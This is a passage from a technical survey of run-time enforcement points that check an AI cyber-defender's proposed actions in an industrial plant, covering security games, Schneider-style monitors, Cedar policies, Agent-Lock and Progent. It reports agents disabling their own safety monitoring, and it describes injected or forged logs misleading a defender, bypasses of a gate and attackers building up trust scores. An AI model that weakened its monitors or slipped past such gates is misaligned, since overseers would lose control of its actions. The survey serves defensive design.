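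Their example is a coding agent that must make a payment system reject invalid bank account numbers. In one run, the agent writes the check directly, and the run passes. In another, it uses a library that is not on the approved list, and the run fails. In a third, it writes different code with the same listed properties as the first, so the run passes and the two count as equivalent. An auditor can work from the record of the starting state, the steps, the check results and the accepted state, without running the model again.

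For a defender, the listed properties might be which machine an action affects and whether a PLC will stop. Two runs that explain an alert differently but propose resetting the same HMI would then be equivalent. The timing of the check is stricter than in the coding example, because code can be rejected harmlessly after it is written, but a check after a PLC restarts is too late to prevent the stop. Mandl and colleagues therefore require a check before any irreversible effect.

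The paper presents the approach as a concept and does not test it. The exit check protects only the properties that someone listed. In the banking example, nobody specified whether account numbers in lower-case letters should count as valid, so two accepted programs could treat them differently. If a second language model performs the exit check, the results of the check may also vary.

### The objection from predictability

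Research on security games, which models how a defender with limited resources should guard several targets, suggests an objection to fixed defences:

1. An attacker can learn the defender's rule by watching it, probing it or buying the same product.
2. A fixed rule always gives the same response in the same circumstances, so the attacker can predict that response.
3. The defender can't protect everything at once, so some attacks will meet no effective response.
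4. The attacker can choose one of those attacks.

If all four hold, a fixed defence will fail against an informed attacker, and an unpredictable one may do better. A small inspection game shows by how much. Suppose a plant has two PLCs, and its staff can inspect only one each night. Undetected tampering causes a loss of 6 at PLC A and 3 at PLC B, and an inspection prevents the loss. The attacker knows the inspection plan and wants to do as much damage as possible.

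| Plan | Loss if A is the target | Loss if B is the target | Loss against an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always inspect A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Always inspect B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Inspect A with probability 2/3, otherwise B | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If p is the probability of inspecting A, the expected loss is 6(1 − p) at A and 3p at B. The best plan makes the two equal, which gives p = 2/3 and an expected loss of 2. An attacker who knows these probabilities still can't do better. A fixed rotation doesn't help the defender, because an attacker who knows it will strike A on a night when the staff inspect B.

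*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) analyses a general version of this game, in which the defender commits to a randomised plan and the attacker observes it before choosing a target. Los Angeles airport used such a model to place road checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals used one to assign marshals to flights. The paper also proves that, for an important class of these games, the best plan against an attacker who observes it is still a best response when the attacker can't observe it. Publishing the plan can even help the defender. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes a game, analysed by the mathematician Maschler, in which an inspector announces a randomised plan and the other side obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain.

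### Fixed limits with random choices inside them

The objection applies to choices about scarce resources, such as where to inspect tonight. It applies less to an invariant, which can protect one target without leaving another exposed. An attacker who learns that the enforcement point will never stop the last running PLC still can't stop that PLC by fooling the proposer.

A defender can therefore keep its limits fixed and randomise within them. Air marshal scheduling already works this way, since each random assignment has to be a tour that a marshal can fly. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) also models a defender that draws at random from monitoring plans within its resource limits. Random draws can still be audited. If the defender logs a secret seed, an auditor can later reproduce every draw, while an attacker without the seed can't predict the next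 one as long as the random number generator is cryptographically secure.

This reply fails if the attacker can see the draw before acting. In the inspection game, such an attacker would strike B on the two thirds of nights when the staff inspect A, and strike A on the other nights. The average loss would be 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 6 = 4, which is worse than always inspecting A. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) avoids the problem by assuming that the attacker has to plan before the defender draws. That assumption is reasonable for someone planning an attack on an airport, but much less so for an intruder already on a supervisory host who can watch inspection traffic arrive.

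The reply also fails when the limits permit only one action, because the defender then has nothing to randomise. An attacker may be able to force this situation. Under the rule that one PLC must keep running, an intruder could crash the first PLC and then tamper with the second, knowing that the enforcement point would block a reset of the second while the first was down. The second tank would then overflow without the rule being broken, unless the designers had provided another response, such as handing the valves to an operator.

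## Which rules can be enforced at run time

An enforcement point can easily enforce the rule "never isolate this server" by refusing any order to isolate it, but it can't enforce "remove the intruder" just by refusing orders. Research on operating systems, which began in the 1970s, explains which rules a monitor can enforce and what powers it needs.

### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The main danger was a legitimate user who wrote a program to get at other people's secrets. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The design has three requirements:

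- programs can't reach anything without invoking the monitor;
- nobody can tamper with it;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson's example of a failure was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But for tasks such as input and output, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran without that restriction. The operating system was therefore part of the security mechanism, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely. Several teams of testers had broken into it. Even if they had failed, that would have proved little, because break-in tests can't show that a system has no flaws.

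### A defender with administrator credentials

An AI defender that holds administrator passwords can bypass the enforcement point. By Anderson's reasoning about GCOS III, the defender is then part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements as the monitor, because it can act without the monitor. Engineers would have to analyse the language model completely, which the design was supposed to avoid.

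Moving the passwords to the enforcement point closes the most obvious way around it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a gate for AI agents that uses practical measures, rather than a proof, to make sure every action passes through it. One measure scans the agent's code for direct calls that skip the gate. The scan misses calls whose destination the code chooses at run time, so it mostly catches accidental bypasses. A stronger measure runs the agent's tool inside a restricted network whose only route out is through the gate. Only the network restriction offers much protection if an attacker may control the defender.

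Administrator rights also let a defender edit the policy or shut down the program that applies it. This can happen without an attacker. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring after taking routine coding instructions as permission (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A defender whose ordinary actions include resetting hosts and revoking accounts may also propose resetting the enforcement point's host or revoking its account, so the policy has to cover those cases. Separate hardware can protect the enforcement point more strongly than file permissions can.

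The size requirement rules out a second language model as the enforcement point. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a gate that checks every tool call with no model in the decision path. *Agenra* (2026) goes further, with a core whose properties its developers proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proofs don't cover the Python code that carries calls to the core, the declarations about where data came from or the behaviour of outside tools, so these must all be trusted. The core checks that an approval exists and hasn't been used before, but not whether the reviewer was right to give it.

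### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break the policy. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. The proof starts from three limits on the monitor:

1. It observes a single run, so the policy must judge each run on its own.
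2. It can't foresee later steps, so it can't let a violation pass in the hope that something will repair it. The run might end first.
3. It has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

Together these give the formal definition of a safety property. If a run σ violates the policy, there is some step i such that

σ₁σ₂…σᵢ followed by τ violates the policy, for every continuation τ.

In other words, each violation happens at a definite step, and nothing that follows can undo it.

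The first limit prevents run-time enforcement of some secrecy rules, such as "an outsider can't work out from the defender's responses which hosts it watches". Whether a response gives this away depends on how the defender would have responded in other circumstances, and a record of one run doesn't contain that.

"Eventually remove the intruder" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. However long the intruder has been in the network, the defender could still remove it later, so the monitor can never detect a violation. In Schneider's example from online commerce, a monitor can forbid a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except delivering the service, but the seller can comply by doing nothing. Similarly, an enforcement point could forbid a defender that has isolated a host from doing anything except reconnecting it, but this wouldn't make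 the defender reconnect it.

### An automaton for the last path

Schneider describes enforceable policies with security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, one or more initial states, a set of inputs, and a transition function that gives the permitted next states for each state and input. The monitor feeds the automaton each action just before it happens. If the automaton has a transition for that input, the action goes ahead and the state changes. Otherwise, the monitor stops the run.

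Suppose a plant's monitoring server collects logs from the control network over two links, A and B. The rule "never cut the last path to the monitoring server" needs three states:

| Current state | Cut A | Cut B | Restore A | Restore B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both links up | Only B up | Only A up | Both up | Both up |
| Only A up | **No transition** | Only A up | Only A up | Both up |
| Only B up | Only B up | **No transition** | Both up | Only B up |

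The automaton starts with both links up. The defender suspects an intruder on link A and proposes four actions in turn:

1. Cut A. The state becomes "only B up".
2. Restore A. Both links are up again.
3. Cut B. The state becomes "only A up".
4. Cut A. There is no transition, so the monitor stops it.

The monitor allowed "cut A" at the start and rejected the same command three steps later, because the automaton's state had changed in between.

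In Schneider's basic model, the monitor stops the whole program. Plant operators would usually prefer it to refuse only the one order and let the defender choose another. Schneider shows that giving monitors this option doesn't change which policies they can enforce. He also shows that when two monitors check every action and either can refuse it, both policies hold. Engineers can therefore write and test the rule about the monitoring server separately from a rule about the PLCs.

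Connecting the automaton to the real network is often the hard part. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages works only if someone has identified every way to send one. Likewise, "cut A" has to include deleting a route, switching off a port, blocking a subnet and restarting the switch that carries the link. If the designers forget the restart, the automaton will still show link A as up while the switch is down.

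### Events that a monitor can't block

A construction crew could cut link B while link A is down. The automaton has no transition for a cut in that state, but rejecting the event would be pointless because the cable is already broken.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, deal with such events by dividing actions into two groups. A monitor can prevent controllable actions, but it can only record observable ones. They compare two policies with time limits:

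- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this by refusing logins until enough time has passed.
- After a request, delivery must follow within three time units. A monitor that only blocks can't enforce this, because the violation happens when the clock ticks past the limit, and nothing can stop the clock.

Both are safety properties, so being a safety property isn't enough to make a policy enforceable. Schneider had already noted this exception. Basin and colleagues give exact conditions for a monitor that can only stop actions. Every violation must become irreparable at an action the monitor can stop. A program must be able to decide whether any given sequence of actions can still belong to a permitted run. And the policy must permit the starting point, before any action has occurred.

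The rule "The monitoring server always has a working path" does not meet the condition about controllable actions, because a broken cable can violate it. "The defender never cuts the last working path" does, because only the defender's own actions can violate it. To apply this second rule correctly after cable faults, the automaton must also take those faults as inputs and have a fourth state, "no link up", which only a fault can lead to.

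Similarly, a component that filters the defender's orders can observe an intruder's moves but can't block them, so it can't enforce "the intruder never reaches a PLC", however carefully the rule is worded. A firewall between the supervisory hosts and the PLCs can enforce part of this rule, because it can drop the intruder's packets.

Basin and colleagues prove that if a finite-state automaton describes a policy, an algorithm can decide whether the policy is enforceable and, if it is, build the monitor. The computation is very slow in the worst case, but it is practical for an automaton with three or four states. Some policies need an unlimited memory stack, such as "after a failure, undo all earlier actions in reverse order", and no algorithm can decide this for all of them.

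### Holding and inserting actions

A monitor can enforce more rules if, besides halting the program, it can suppress an action while the program continues, or insert an action of its own. Ligatti and colleagues analyse such monitors in *Edit automata*.

Suppose a plant requires a defender that isolates a server to also switch to its backup, in either order. Isolating the server first breaks this rule, but switching to the backup afterward repairs the violation, so the rule isn't a safety property. A monitor that can only block actions would have to enforce a stricter rule, refusing every isolation until the backup was running. An edit automaton can hold the isolation order until the defender orders the switch, then release both. If the defender never orders the switch, the server isn't isolated and the rule still holds.

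*Kairos* (2026) applies this idea to language-model agents. The paper argues that a monitor that must release or refuse each action immediately often lacks the information to decide, so it will either block legitimate work or let attacks through. The monitor in *Kairos* can hold an action's effects in a staging area and check them before they become final. If the monitor then refuses them, it has to tell the agent, which would otherwise continue as if the action had taken place. A defender could stage a set of new firewall rules in this way. Holding is less useful in an emergency, because a compromised server stays connected while the order to isolate it is held.

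A monitor that can insert actions can enforce some deadlines. "Isolate a host within 30 seconds of confirmed compromise" has the same form as the delivery policy, so a monitor that can only block actions cannot enforce it. A monitor that can order the isolation itself needs only a timer. If isolation takes up to five seconds, the monitor must send the order no later than 25 seconds after confirmation. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which studies how software could enforce data protection law, calls an action causable if the enforcer can trigger it and suppressable if the enforcer can prevent it. The system's design determines which actions are causable or suppressable. Isolation is causable only if the enforcement point has credentials for the network switch and the switch reliably carries out the order in time.

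### Sorting defence rules

A domain controller is the server that checks logins for a whole Windows network, so isolating it can lock out every operator. A rule that protects it is among the easiest to enforce:

| Rule | Type | What the enforcement point needs |
|---|---|---|
| Never isolate a domain controller | Safety | The power to block, and a correct list of domain controllers |
| Never cut the last working path to the monitoring server | Safety | The power to block, and reliable reports on each link |
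| Isolate within 30 seconds of confirmed compromise | Safety, with a deadline | The power to isolate hosts itself, and a clock |
| Pair every isolation with a switch to the backup | Not a safety property | The power to hold orders |
| Eventually remove the intruder | Liveness | No set of powers is enough |

Inserting actions doesn't solve the last case, because "remove the intruder" specifies a result, not an action. The enforcement point can order resets and new passwords, but it can't confirm that the intruder has gone. A practical substitute is "within 30 minutes of confirmed compromise, reset the host and replace every password used on it". This is a safety property with a deadline, and an enforcement point with the right credentials can meet it. The substitute is weaker, since an intruder with a second foothold would still have access after the reset.

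Rules that require action can conflict with rules that forbid it. If someone confirms that the domain controller is compromised, the 30-second rule requires isolation and the domain controller rule prohibits it. Prohibitions never conflict with each other, because a defender can satisfy them all by doing nothing. If a policy includes deadlines, its designers have to look for conflicts in advance and decide which rule takes priority.

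### When inaction is the harm

Schneider notes that a stricter policy never violates a safety property, and that the strictest one permits no runs. An enforcement point that refuses every order would therefore satisfy every prohibition in the table, but in the KTH network it would also leave the attacker free to corrupt both tanks.

The theory works well for a program that might leak files, because a stopped program can't leak any more. But when a defender is stopped, the intruder keeps going. A gate that only blocks actions can prevent a defender from causing certain kinds of damage, but it can't make the defender effective.

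Blocking actions can still improve results. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small, fixed checks on a tool-using agent's actions raised both its success rate and its safety. The checks stopped actions that would have corrupted the database beyond recovery, so the agent still had a chance to finish its task. Likewise, a defender that is blocked from cutting off its own monitoring server keeps the data it needs for its next decision. The benefit depends on whether the agent can propose a better action after a refusal.

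Giving the enforcement point the power to act fills this gap, but the extra code makes it harder to verify. The enforcement point also needs a trustworthy signal that a compromise is "confirmed". If a learned detector supplies that signal, the enforcement point will promptly isolate a host after every false alarm. An attacker who can forge the signal can choose which host goes offline.

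## Checking an AI agent's proposed actions against a written policy

Most enforcement points for AI agents check tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, for example "reset host" with the target "HMI 1".

### From tool call to verdict

An enforcement point can handle a call in five steps:

1. Check that the call has the right form, with a known type of action and a valid target.
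2. Look up the target in the asset inventory and the agent in the identity directory.
3. Evaluate the policy, using the call and the facts from the lookup.
4. Return a verdict. If the verdict is "allow", the enforcement point carries out the call with its own credentials. Otherwise, it refuses the call or passes it to a person.
5. Write a log entry with the call, the facts, the policy version and the verdict.

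The lookup matters because the agent can write anything in its arguments. A rule that relied on an argument such as "critical machine: no" would fail as soon as an attacker misled the agent. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* (2026) makes the same distinction in a shopping example. The customer's status comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the model supplies the order quantity, so the policy has to limit that quantity.

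The following policy for the KTH network uses Cedar, an open-source policy language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"defender",
  action == Action::"resetHost",
  resource in Zone::"supervisory"
);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"resetHost",
  resource
) when { resource.loadingPlcProgram };
```

The permit rule lets the defender reset any supervisory host. The forbid rule stops anyone from resetting a host while an engineer is using it to load a program onto a PLC. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. Suppose the defender asks to reset an idle HMI, and then the workstation while an engineer is loading a program:

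| | Reset HMI 1 | Reset the workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Zone in the inventory | Supervisory | Supervisory |
| Loading a PLC program | No | Yes |
| Permit rule | Matches | Matches |
| Forbid rule | Doesn't match | Matches |
| Verdict | Allow | Deny |

Cedar would also deny a request to restart a PLC, because no permit rule matches it. With this "deny by default" approach, a forgotten permit rule prevents the defender from taking a useful action but doesn't allow a dangerous one.

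Missing data can let a dangerous action through, just as a forgotten forbid rule can. Suppose the workstation's record has no entry for program loading. The forbid rule then causes an error. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar ignores rules that cause errors. Only the permit rule remains, so the reset goes ahead. Cedar's validator can prevent this by checking the rules against a schema, which describes the data each record must contain. But the validator's guarantee holds only if the actual records match the schema.

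### Agent-Lock

Addington's February 2026 workshop paper, *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, applies this design to a security operations centre (SOC). Its system, Agent-Lock, sits between a language-model agent and the tools that isolate hosts, block addresses and revoke accounts.

The agent has to propose each action in a fixed format that includes the target, the supporting evidence and a plan for undoing the action. Agent-Lock compares the proposal with several kinds of records:

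- Asset tiers show how critical each machine is. Tier 0 is the most critical and includes domain controllers.
- Change tickets show who approved a change, what it covers and which actions it permits during a maintenance window.
- Action budgets limit how many disruptive actions the agent may take against a machine or account in a given period.
- A dependency map shows which connections the monitoring and login systems need.
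- Trust scores rate sources of evidence. A web visitor's browser description gets a low score because anyone can forge it.

Agent-Lock works in three stages. Before the agent reads a log, the first stage neutralises text that looks like an instruction and labels each field with its source. The second, plan-level stage checks a single proposed action, and the third, sequence-level stage checks the combined effect of several actions. For example, the sequence-level stage calls in a person when the agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds. In the KTH network, a budget of one host reset every ten minutes would stop a misled defender from resetting all three supervisory hosts in quick succession, even if the policy permitted each reset.

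After each incident, Agent-Lock moves a source's trust score toward 1 if its evidence led to a good outcome and toward 0 if it didn't. With a learning rate of 0.1, a score of 0.80 would rise to 0.82 or fall to 0.72. An attacker might therefore raise a source's score by feeding accurate evidence through it for long enough, then use the source to deceive the agent. This can't weaken the protection of Tier-0 assets, because the rule for them doesn't use trust scores.

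### The Tier-0 theorem

The rule for Tier 0 is simple:

BLOCK if the action is disruptive and its target is a Tier-0 asset.

Addington's theorem states that, with this rule in force, no executed action can disrupt a Tier-0 asset. It rests on three assumptions:

- The tier labels of Tier-0 assets are correct, and Agent-Lock treats any unknown machine as Tier 0.
- The tools carry out allowed actions faithfully, with no side effects beyond those in the model.
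- An attacker can alter at most one of the log records behind each decision, and can't alter Agent-Lock's code or the asset records.

A forged log may change what the agent proposes, but it does not change the verdict, because the rule depends only on the type of action and the tier of the target. This proof does not need the limit of one forged record. The rule would still block the action if an attacker forged every log, but the guarantee depends heavily on the asset records being intact.

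The proof covers only direct targets. Suppose a domain controller connects to the network through a single switch that the inventory lists as Tier 2. An order to isolate the switch doesn't target a Tier-0 asset, so the rule doesn't block it, and the domain controller goes offline. Agent-Lock handles such dependencies with a separate reachability rule, which blocks any sequence of actions that would disconnect a core monitoring or login server from the SOC. That rule can't protect a connection that is missing from the dependency map.

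The theorem also depends on a complete list of disruptive actions. Addington's examples are isolating a host, shutting it down, revoking a user and changing access permissions. They don't include blocking an address or killing a process, although either could put a domain controller out of service. The paper's sample code protects Tier-0 assets only from isolation and shutdown.

Agent-Lock copies the tier labels from the asset database every hour and then caches them for up to 60 minutes. These delays can add up, so an old label can stay in use for almost two hours after it changes in the database. A new machine that is missing from the records is still protected, because Agent-Lock treats it as Tier 0. But if staff turn an existing Tier-2 server into a domain controller, the agent may be able to isolate it until the new label takes effect.

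### Fifty synthetic incidents

Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 synthetic incidents, running each five times. The incidents combined traffic data from Bot-IoT, a public dataset of network attacks, with made-up security records. Twenty were clear threats, 15 were unusual but low-risk activity, ten contained prompt injections, and five contained forged logs that implicated the organisation's own machines. Addington compared Agent-Lock with GPT-4 acting without checks and with a version that checked only the format of each action.

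| Measure | No checks | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful remediation of threats | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Violations in low-risk incidents | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Violations in incidents with injections or forged logs | 22% | 18% | 0% |
| Valid actions wrongly refused | – | – | 6% |

A violation here means the agent carried out a destructive or incorrect action. The checks added an average of 54 milliseconds, while the model took two to five seconds to respond. The wrongly refused actions are a more serious problem than the delay, since each one leaves a real attack running.

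These experiments tested only the plan-level stage, not the reachability rule or the action budgets, which are supposed to handle the cases the theorem leaves out. Addington lists long action sequences and outdated records among the next things to test. The sample is also small. Even if the 30 incidents without a clear threat were a random sample of real ones, zero violations would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

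A further test supports checking where evidence comes from. None of the ten injections succeeded with the trust check on, but eight did with it off, because the engine approved any properly formatted action. In the main test, however, the agent without any checks had a violation rate of 22% across the injections and forged logs. Even if all those violations came from injections, only about a third of the injections would have succeeded. The paper doesn't explain why removing one check led to worse results than removing them all.

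Another weakness is that the sample code for the trust check takes the name of the evidence source from the agent's own proposal. Unless another component confirms that the evidence came from that source, a misled agent could name a trusted sensor as the source of something it read in a forged log.

### An engine tested against a proved model

The Tier-0 theorem is about a rule and assumes the program applying that rule has no bugs. People who call an enforcement system "verified" often merge three separate claims: that the engine applies every policy correctly, that the policy is consistent, and that the policy is right for the site. Cedar's developers have strong evidence that its engine is correct and have built tools for checking a policy's consistency.

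Disselkoen and colleagues wrote a model of Cedar in the proof language Lean and proved seven properties of it. They include the following:

- If no permit rule matches, the engine denies the request.
- If a forbid rule matches, the engine denies the request whatever the permit rules are.
- The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.
- A rule that passes the validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a name with a number.
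- Every evaluation finishes.

The Lean model has 1,673 lines of code, and the proofs take another 5,714. Customers run a separate implementation, written in 15,693 lines of Rust. The developers haven't proved that the Rust code matches the model. They test it by generating millions of random combinations of policies, records and requests and comparing the two programs' decisions. Each daily test runs for six hours.

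The proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, including one that could keep it running forever. Random testing found another 21 bugs in various components. It found eight of these by writing a policy out as text, reading it back in and checking that it was still the same policy. The developers have no Lean model of the parser, which reads the text of a policy, so their proofs don't rule out the engine receiving a different rule from the one someone wrote.

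The engine is also fast, with the Rust version taking a median of 10 microseconds to decide a request in testing. *Cedar* (2024) reports that it ran 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego, another widely used policy language. The engine could make thousands of such decisions in Agent-Lock's 54 milliseconds, so fetching current data about the network is likely to take longer than applying the rules.

### Finding contradictions in a policy

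Cedar's tools check a policy for consistency by translating it into logical formulas for a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. For example, the tools can check whether a new policy allows any request that the old one denied. If such a request exists, the solver can produce it as a counterexample; otherwise, it proves that there is none.

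AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* (2025) shows how comparing two versions of a policy with a solver catches mistakes that are easy to overlook. In its example, a photo-sharing service lets owners see all their photos and lets everyone else see public image files. A developer splits the original rule into three, one of which forbids access to private files. The solver shows that the new version is stricter, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. AWS has proved in Lean that the translation of policies into formulas is correct, so the comparison covers every possible request and doesn't raise false alarms.

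The tools can also find a rule that never matches, or a permit rule that has no effect because a forbid rule always overrides it. In an example from AWS's post on AgentCore, someone adds a condition to an exception. This appears to make the policy stricter, but the exception now applies less often, so the policy allows more.

A consistent policy can still be dangerous. The two-rule policy for the KTH network lets the defender reset both HMIs and the workstation one after another, which would leave operators with no view of the tanks. The solver wouldn't flag this, because the rules don't contradict each other. Cedar also doesn't store earlier requests, so it can't enforce "reset only one host at a time" by itself. The enforcement point would have to track which hosts are running and supply that information with each request. Some policy languages for agents have limited built-in support for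 history, such as the one in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), which can limit how many times an agent calls a function.

### Cedar in front of AI agents

AWS now uses Cedar to control AI agents on AgentCore, its commercial platform for running them. A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every call unless a policy permits it. When the agent requests its list of tools, the gateway omits any that the policy would always deny. If a tool for opening breakers isn't listed, the agent is less likely to try to use it. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the platform logs every decision for later audit. These controls apply only to calls that pass through the gateway.

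Administrators can write the rules in Cedar or describe them in English. If they use English, a language model drafts the Cedar rules. The platform's validator then checks that the rules refer to real tools and arguments, and the solver looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. These checks catch many drafting errors, but a rule that names the wrong machine can pass both.

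### Other enforcement systems for agents

Several research systems use similar methods, but they differ in who writes the rules and what the proof covers. In *AgentSpec* (2025), users write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. For a defender, the trigger could be a reset command, the condition that the target is a PLC, and the response to ask an operator. The systems below also use a solver or a proof.

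*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the policy for each task. If a user asks an agent to summarise an email, the first policy might allow only a search for that email. The model proposes changes as the agent learns more, and an SMT solver checks whether each change narrows or expands the agent's permissions. Changes that narrow them take effect immediately, while expansions need approval. The agent therefore can't gain permissions without approval, even if an attacker fools the model that writes the policy.

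This reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in a tool's output could cause an update that loosens the policy. The solver check addresses this, unless the operator has set the system to approve every expansion automatically.

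Writing the first policy is harder for a network defender. Progent derives it from the user's request, which is reasonable to trust. A defender's task often begins with an alert that an attacker may have partly written. A model that drafted the first policy from that alert could grant a dangerous permission, and there would be no earlier policy to compare it with.

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes both the policy, as a Python function, and the formal conditions the function must meet. A verifier then tries to prove that the function meets them for all inputs, and the model revises its work if the proof fails. But at run time, another language-model component reads the agent's data and fills in the function's arguments. Suppose the function correctly refuses to isolate a host when the argument "is a domain controller" is true. If that component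 wrongly enters "false", the verified function will allow the isolation. An enforcement point could avoid this by taking the value from an asset inventory instead.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that uses no language model. People write the rules as logical axioms, and a fixed program translates each proposed action into a formula. An SMT solver then tests whether the formula is consistent with the axioms and the current state. If it isn't, the system blocks the action.

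The main test by Wu and colleagues involved an agent that could transfer up to 500 units a day. An attacker might try to get around the limit with three transfers of 200. The third would raise the total to 600, which contradicts the axiom that the total never exceeds 500. A simpler access-control system that judged each transfer separately was only 50% accurate with four of the five models that produced usable runs. The solver-based system made no errors with any of the five, and the solver took an average of 0.44 milliseconds. Wu and colleagues describe these experiments as illustrations of the mechanism, not as statistical evidence of security.

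They also prove by induction that every state the system reaches satisfies the axioms. This requires the formal model to describe each action's real effects accurately.

The proof also requires the state and the action to determine the outcome completely, as they do for transfers. Suppose an axiom forbids restarting a PLC while its tank is more than 90% full, but the state doesn't include the tank's level. The solver could assign the level a value of 50%, find no contradiction and approve the restart. When readings are missing or uncertain, it is safer to check whether any possible level would break the rule.

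| System | Who writes the rules | What the proof or solver establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | A language model, for each task | The agent gains no permissions without approval | Whether the first policy and the approvals are right |
| VeriGuard (Miculicich and colleagues) | A language model, with answers from the user if available | The policy code meets its formal conditions | Whether the conditions are right and the arguments are true |
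| Provably Secure Agent Guardrail (Wu and colleagues) | People | Every state the system reaches satisfies the axioms | Whether the axioms are complete and the model of each action is accurate |

### Getting the policy right

These proofs don't show that the rules are the ones the site needs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their system proves only that an agent hasn't broken the stated axioms, so an agent could exploit a hazard that nobody wrote down. In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) design their enforcement system to withstand an AI with unlimited intelligence, but they assume that people can write rules good enough for foreseeable risks, which may be the design's least certain assumption for a large plant.

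Coding the rules by hand is slow. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, cite a study in which researchers wrote 88 safety rules in English for a medical-records agent but hand-coded only 23 of them. Their system uses a language model to translate the rules into Cedar. Cedar's tools check each draft for errors and contradictions, and a second language model judges whether the draft matches the original text.

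Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the agent against the Cedar policy. It would have blocked 167 of 300 runs on ordinary tasks, all recorded with the 23 hand-coded rules already in force. They take this as a sign that the policy covers more of the 88 rules. But 86 of the 300 runs included an attempt to change a record, and the policy would have blocked 85 of those. Many of the blocks came from rules that require the agent to confirm a change first, so a live agent might have succeeded on a second attempt. The replay couldn't test this, so the high block rate could mean either that the policy is thorough or that it prevents useful work.

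Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) tried to measure correctness directly in *AutoCedar*. Their system first breaks the written requirements into small statements for a person or a language model to approve. It then uses these statements to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny. A language model writes the policy, and the solver checks it against these conditions and returns counterexamples until it passes.

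The test used 200 cases, each with a known correct policy. AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. It failed to finish three cases. In the other 19, the policy passed every check but was wrong because the plan was wrong. In 17 of these, the plan required the policy to allow requests that the correct policy denied. The study didn't evaluate the version in which a person approves the statements, so it doesn't show how many of these errors a human reviewer would catch.

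A small misreading can cause such an error. In one of the paper's examples, a musician wants band members to be able to download her album. If the system records "band member" as a general role, members of any band can download it. The same mistake could occur at a plant if the system applied "operators may approve a restart" to all operators when the rule should cover only those of a particular unit. The solver would then confirm that the policy gives every operator this power, as the approved plan requires.

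For a defender, an overly broad permission is usually the more dangerous error. Cedar offers some protection because its forbid rules override its permit rules. Plant engineers can write a few prohibitions by hand for the worst hazards and let a language model draft the permissions. As long as the model can't edit the prohibitions and the data used by the prohibitions is correct, no mistake in the drafted permissions can override them.

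## Computing permitted responses from a model of the plant

Engineers can only write rules against hazards they have thought of. They might forbid restarting a PLC when the tank it controls is nearly full, without noticing that a half-full tank can also overflow if the restart takes long enough. Controller synthesis reduces the risk of missing a hazard by computing the rules. Engineers supply a model of what the plant can do and a requirement, such as "the tank never overflows", and an algorithm works out which actions are safe in each state or shows that no controller can meet the requirement.

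### Events that nobody can prevent

The basic theory is supervisory control, which Ramadge and Wonham began in the 1980s and surveyed in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). It describes a plant as a set of states and the events that move the plant from one state to another. A supervisor watches the events and, like the monitors that Basin and colleagues analysed, can prevent only the controllable ones, such as an order to restart a PLC. It cannot prevent uncontrollable events, such as a machine breakdown or a lost packet.

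A supervisor can enforce a requirement exactly only if uncontrollable events can't break it. Ramadge and Wonham write this controllability condition as

KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

Here L is the set of event sequences the plant can produce, K is the set of permitted sequences (including the beginnings of longer ones), and Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events. If the plant can produce a permitted sequence followed by an uncontrollable event, K must contain that extended sequence too.

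If K fails this test, the supervisor must enforce something stricter. Ramadge and Wonham show that K has a single largest part that passes, because the union of two sets that pass also passes. The matching supervisor is maximally permissive, so it disables an action only if allowing it could lead to a violation that the supervisor could no longer prevent. In an AI defender, this leaves the proposer as much freedom as the requirement allows. The largest part may be empty, in which case no supervisor exists.

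### Removing unsafe states

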